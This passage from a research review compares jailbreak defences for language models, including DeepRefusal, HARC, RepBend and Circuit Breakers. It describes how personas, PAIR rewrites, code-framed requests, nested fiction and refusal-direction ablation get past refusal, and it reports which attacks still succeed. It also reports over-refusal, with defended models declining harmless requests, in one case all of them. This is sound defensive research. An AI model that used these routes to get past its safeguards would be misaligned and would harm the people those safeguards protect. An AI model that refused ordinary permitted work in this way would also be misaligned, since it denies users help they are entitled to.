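Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, start from the view that jailbreaks suppress refusal. If that is how jailbreaks work, developers can imitate one by ablating the refusal direction, without collecting any jailbreak prompts. Their method, DeepRefusal, does this at random while training the model to refuse harmful requests:

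x′ = x − Q M (x · r̂) r̂

Q and M are each 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Q is drawn separately for each layer, and M for each token at each layer. Xie and colleagues settled on p = 0.5, so a given token at a given layer loses the direction about a quarter of the time. The model must therefore learn to refuse using other features that distinguish a harmful request. Some training examples also start with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful reply, and the model must still refuse.

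The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded before and after this training.

| Attack | Llama 3 8B | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written templates | 7.0 → 0.0 | 7.6 → 0.0 | 82.8 → 1.5 | 10.6 → 0.0 |
| Request as code | 87.1 → 0.2 | 49.0 → 0.0 | 86.5 → 73.5 | 89.6 → 0.0 |
| Adversarial suffix | 24.0 → 2.0 | 34.0 → 6.0 | 82.0 → 8.0 | 46.0 → 0.0 |
| Refusal direction ablated | 92.5 → 0.2 | 90.4 → 36.9 | not reported | 78.9 → 0.0 |

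Only the first row is relevant to inverted-norm framings. Its templates come from HarmBench, the source of the DAN-type prompts that Arditi and colleagues compared with ablation. The templates rarely worked on three of the models to begin with, so Mistral is the only demanding test. On Mistral, ordinary refusal training lowered the success rate to 17.7%, adding the harmful openings lowered it to 10.1%, and adding the random ablation lowered it to 1.5%.

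Results at lower values of p complicate the explanation. With p = 0.1 on Llama 3, the templates never succeeded, and code attacks succeeded 14.0% of the time, down from 46.7% with no random ablation. Yet ablating the original refusal direction still worked 56.6% of the time. The model became much harder to jailbreak before it could reliably refuse without that direction. General caution doesn't seem to explain this, because refusals of borderline harmless requests rose only from 20.0% to 22.0%. Perhaps prompts only partly weaken the direction, so a little training is enough to resist them.

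The training also protected against the loss of refusal directions that were not removed during training. Xie and colleagues attacked Llama 3 by ablating two other kinds of refusal direction, built with the methods of Wollschläger and colleagues. These attacks succeeded 90.6% and 46.8% of the time before the training, and never succeeded after it. Evidently, a repair based on one direction can work well even if refusal has several.

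DeepRefusal barely changed MMLU scores, but it lowered scores on MT-Bench, a test of open-ended conversation, from 6.89 to 5.94 for Llama 3 and from 6.55 to 5.65 for Mistral. MT-Bench includes some writing and role-play tasks, but Xie and colleagues report only the overall score. Refusal training probably caused most of the loss, since models trained to refuse without DeepRefusal scored 6.27 and 5.33. Refusals of borderline harmless requests also rose with p, reaching 28.5% at the chosen setting and 49.5% when p was 1.

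### Tying refusal to the recognition of harm

*HARC*, by Chua, Wu and colleagues, builds on the view that a model can recognise harm without acting on it. They first compared three attacks on Llama 3.1 8B. DAN left the harmfulness reading high and suppressed the refusal reading, as expected for a persona on this view. PAIR, in which another model rewrites the request, suppressed the harmfulness reading and left the refusal reading high. CodeAttack, which presents the request as code, suppressed both. The suppression view does not easily explain PAIR's success, because the refusal reading was high before the reply began.

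Under DAN and PAIR, both readings were high again once the model was writing its harmful reply. HARC therefore trains the model on activations from the prompt and from the first 32 tokens of the reply. For the prompt, let h be the cosine between the activation at the end of the request and the harmfulness direction. Let r be the cosine between the activation at a template token after the request and the refusal direction. The penalty for a harmful request is

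max(0, 0.5 − h) + max(0, 0.5 − r)

For a harmless request, the penalty is max(0, h) + max(0, r). If a persona leaves h at 0.6 on a harmful request but lowers r to 0.1, the penalty is 0 + 0.4, all from the missing refusal. Chua and colleagues describe this as coupling the two directions, but the penalty scores each reading separately, training the model to have both on harmful requests and neither on harmless ones. Even so, the two directions became more closely aligned in the trained layers. HARC also trains the model directly on refusals and penalises changes to its replies on harmless requests.

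The first four rows below give an average harmfulness rating, rescaled from 0 to 1. The last row gives the refusal rate on harmless XSTest requests, which can sound dangerous. Refusal training and HARC used the same data.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | With refusal training | With HARC | Qwen 2.5 7B | With refusal training | With HARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.470 | 0.047 | 0.060 | 0.748 | 0.157 | 0.140 |
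| Persuasion | 0.655 | 0.037 | 0.010 | 0.728 | 0.275 | 0.040 |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.637 | 0.090 | 0.010 |
| CodeAttack | 0.350 | 0.455 | 0.290 | 0.417 | 0.505 | 0.340 |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.109 | 0.239 | 0.035 | 0.091 | 0.339 | 0.026 |

DeepInception is the closest of these attacks to a hypothetical world, and HARC almost eliminated its effect. Ordinary refusal training also removed most of the effect, but it made the model refuse many more harmless requests. HARC's advantage is mainly that it refuses fewer of them. Chua and colleagues also trained a version without the coupling penalty, but they didn't test it on DeepInception, so we don't know how much the penalty helps against nested fiction.

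In larger models, HARC lowered DeepInception's rating from 0.213 to 0 (Llama 3.1 70B) and from 0.208 to 0.013 (Qwen 2.5 72B). Unnecessary refusals increased in both models. On one test of harmless requests, Qwen's refusal rate rose from 2.7% to 14.8%.

For personas, the only evidence comes from the model's internals. After training, DAN prompts produced harmfulness and refusal readings like those of plain harmful requests, but Chua and colleagues don't report how often DAN still succeeded. They also didn't test harmless fiction or role play.

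CodeAttack remained the most successful attack. Chua and colleagues suggest that its activations provided almost no training signal because they were nearly perpendicular to both directions. That can't be right as stated, because a cosine is most sensitive to change when the vectors are perpendicular. A simpler explanation is that the training data contained no CodeAttack prompts and the model didn't generalise to them from other harmful requests.

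### From a repair to a cause

Researchers have tested each repair on only some of the framings. Lu and colleagues tested personas, Xie and colleagues tested a mixture of human-written templates, and Chua and colleagues measured attack success on nested fiction but not on a persona. None of them reports a separate result for an opposite-day game.

Even a repair that stopped all three types might not reveal a common cause. Take the earlier example based on Farzam and colleagues' model, in which a request scores −4 for harm, 2 for following instructions and 2 for staying in character, and each framing changes the weights enough for the model to comply. Now suppose a defence adds 1 to the weight on harm, whatever the framing:

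game: 2 × (−4) + 3 × 2 = −2

evil twin: 2 × (−4) + 1 × 2 + 2 × 2 = −2

universe: 1 × (−4) + 1 × 2 = −2

The model refuses all three, and a harmless request, which scores 0 for harm, is unaffected. Only the universe framing had changed the weight on harm. The game and the evil twin had added weight to other considerations, but the repair stopped them too because it made harm harder to outweigh.

A filter on finished replies never touches the target model's activations, so the range of attacks it stops can't show how any of them work. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) tests filters of this kind, using separate models to check the target's replies. On one target, a filter lowered one attack's success rate from 74.2% to 1.2% per attempt and another's from 51.7% to 35.3%. Other defences act inside the model but still don't depend on a theory of the attack. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against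 Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) trains a model to treat a harmful request and a rewritten version of it alike. With about 100 such pairs, the method stopped nearly all attacks on most of the five reasoning models tested.

A repair can also stop attacks by making the model refuse almost everything. Chua and colleagues compared HARC with their own version of RepBend, a defence that bends a model's activations away from harmful content. On Qwen 2.5 7B, RepBend brought every attack's rating down to 0.032 or less, but the model refused every prompt in two tests of harmless requests. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, undoing the scenario had a similar side effect on Gemma.

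Encoded requests are the check proposed at the start of this report, since they probably get past refusal by a different route from inverted-norm framings. DeepRefusal stopped both code attacks and human-written templates on three of its four models, so its success on the templates there can't be evidence of a mechanism specific to them. On the fourth, Mistral, it stopped the templates but not the code attacks, which is at least consistent with a difference between the two.

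Failures can be more informative, provided that the repair changed the model internally as intended. Circuit Breakers, a defence that redirects the activations produced by harmful content, lowered the ratings of PAIR and persuasion by about a third on Qwen 2.5 7B but left DeepInception almost unchanged, at 0.647 compared with 0.637. On Llama 3.1 8B, the same defence cut DeepInception from 0.245 to 0.052. Nested fiction may work differently in the two models, or the defence may have redirected activations less well in Qwen, where Chua and colleagues had trouble making it effective.

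In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan report another failure, which is that the persona half of their two-direction repair doesn't generalise. They had to calibrate it for each model, and they don't include it in their standard defence. One repair may therefore not be enough even for personas.

The harmless version of opposite day would be a particularly useful test because it doesn't involve refusal. A defence that only strengthens refusal might make the model decline to play, but it has no obvious way to restore the true answers. If activation capping restored them, that would be good evidence that the game depends on a change of character. It would also be a drawback of capping, since the user had asked for the game.
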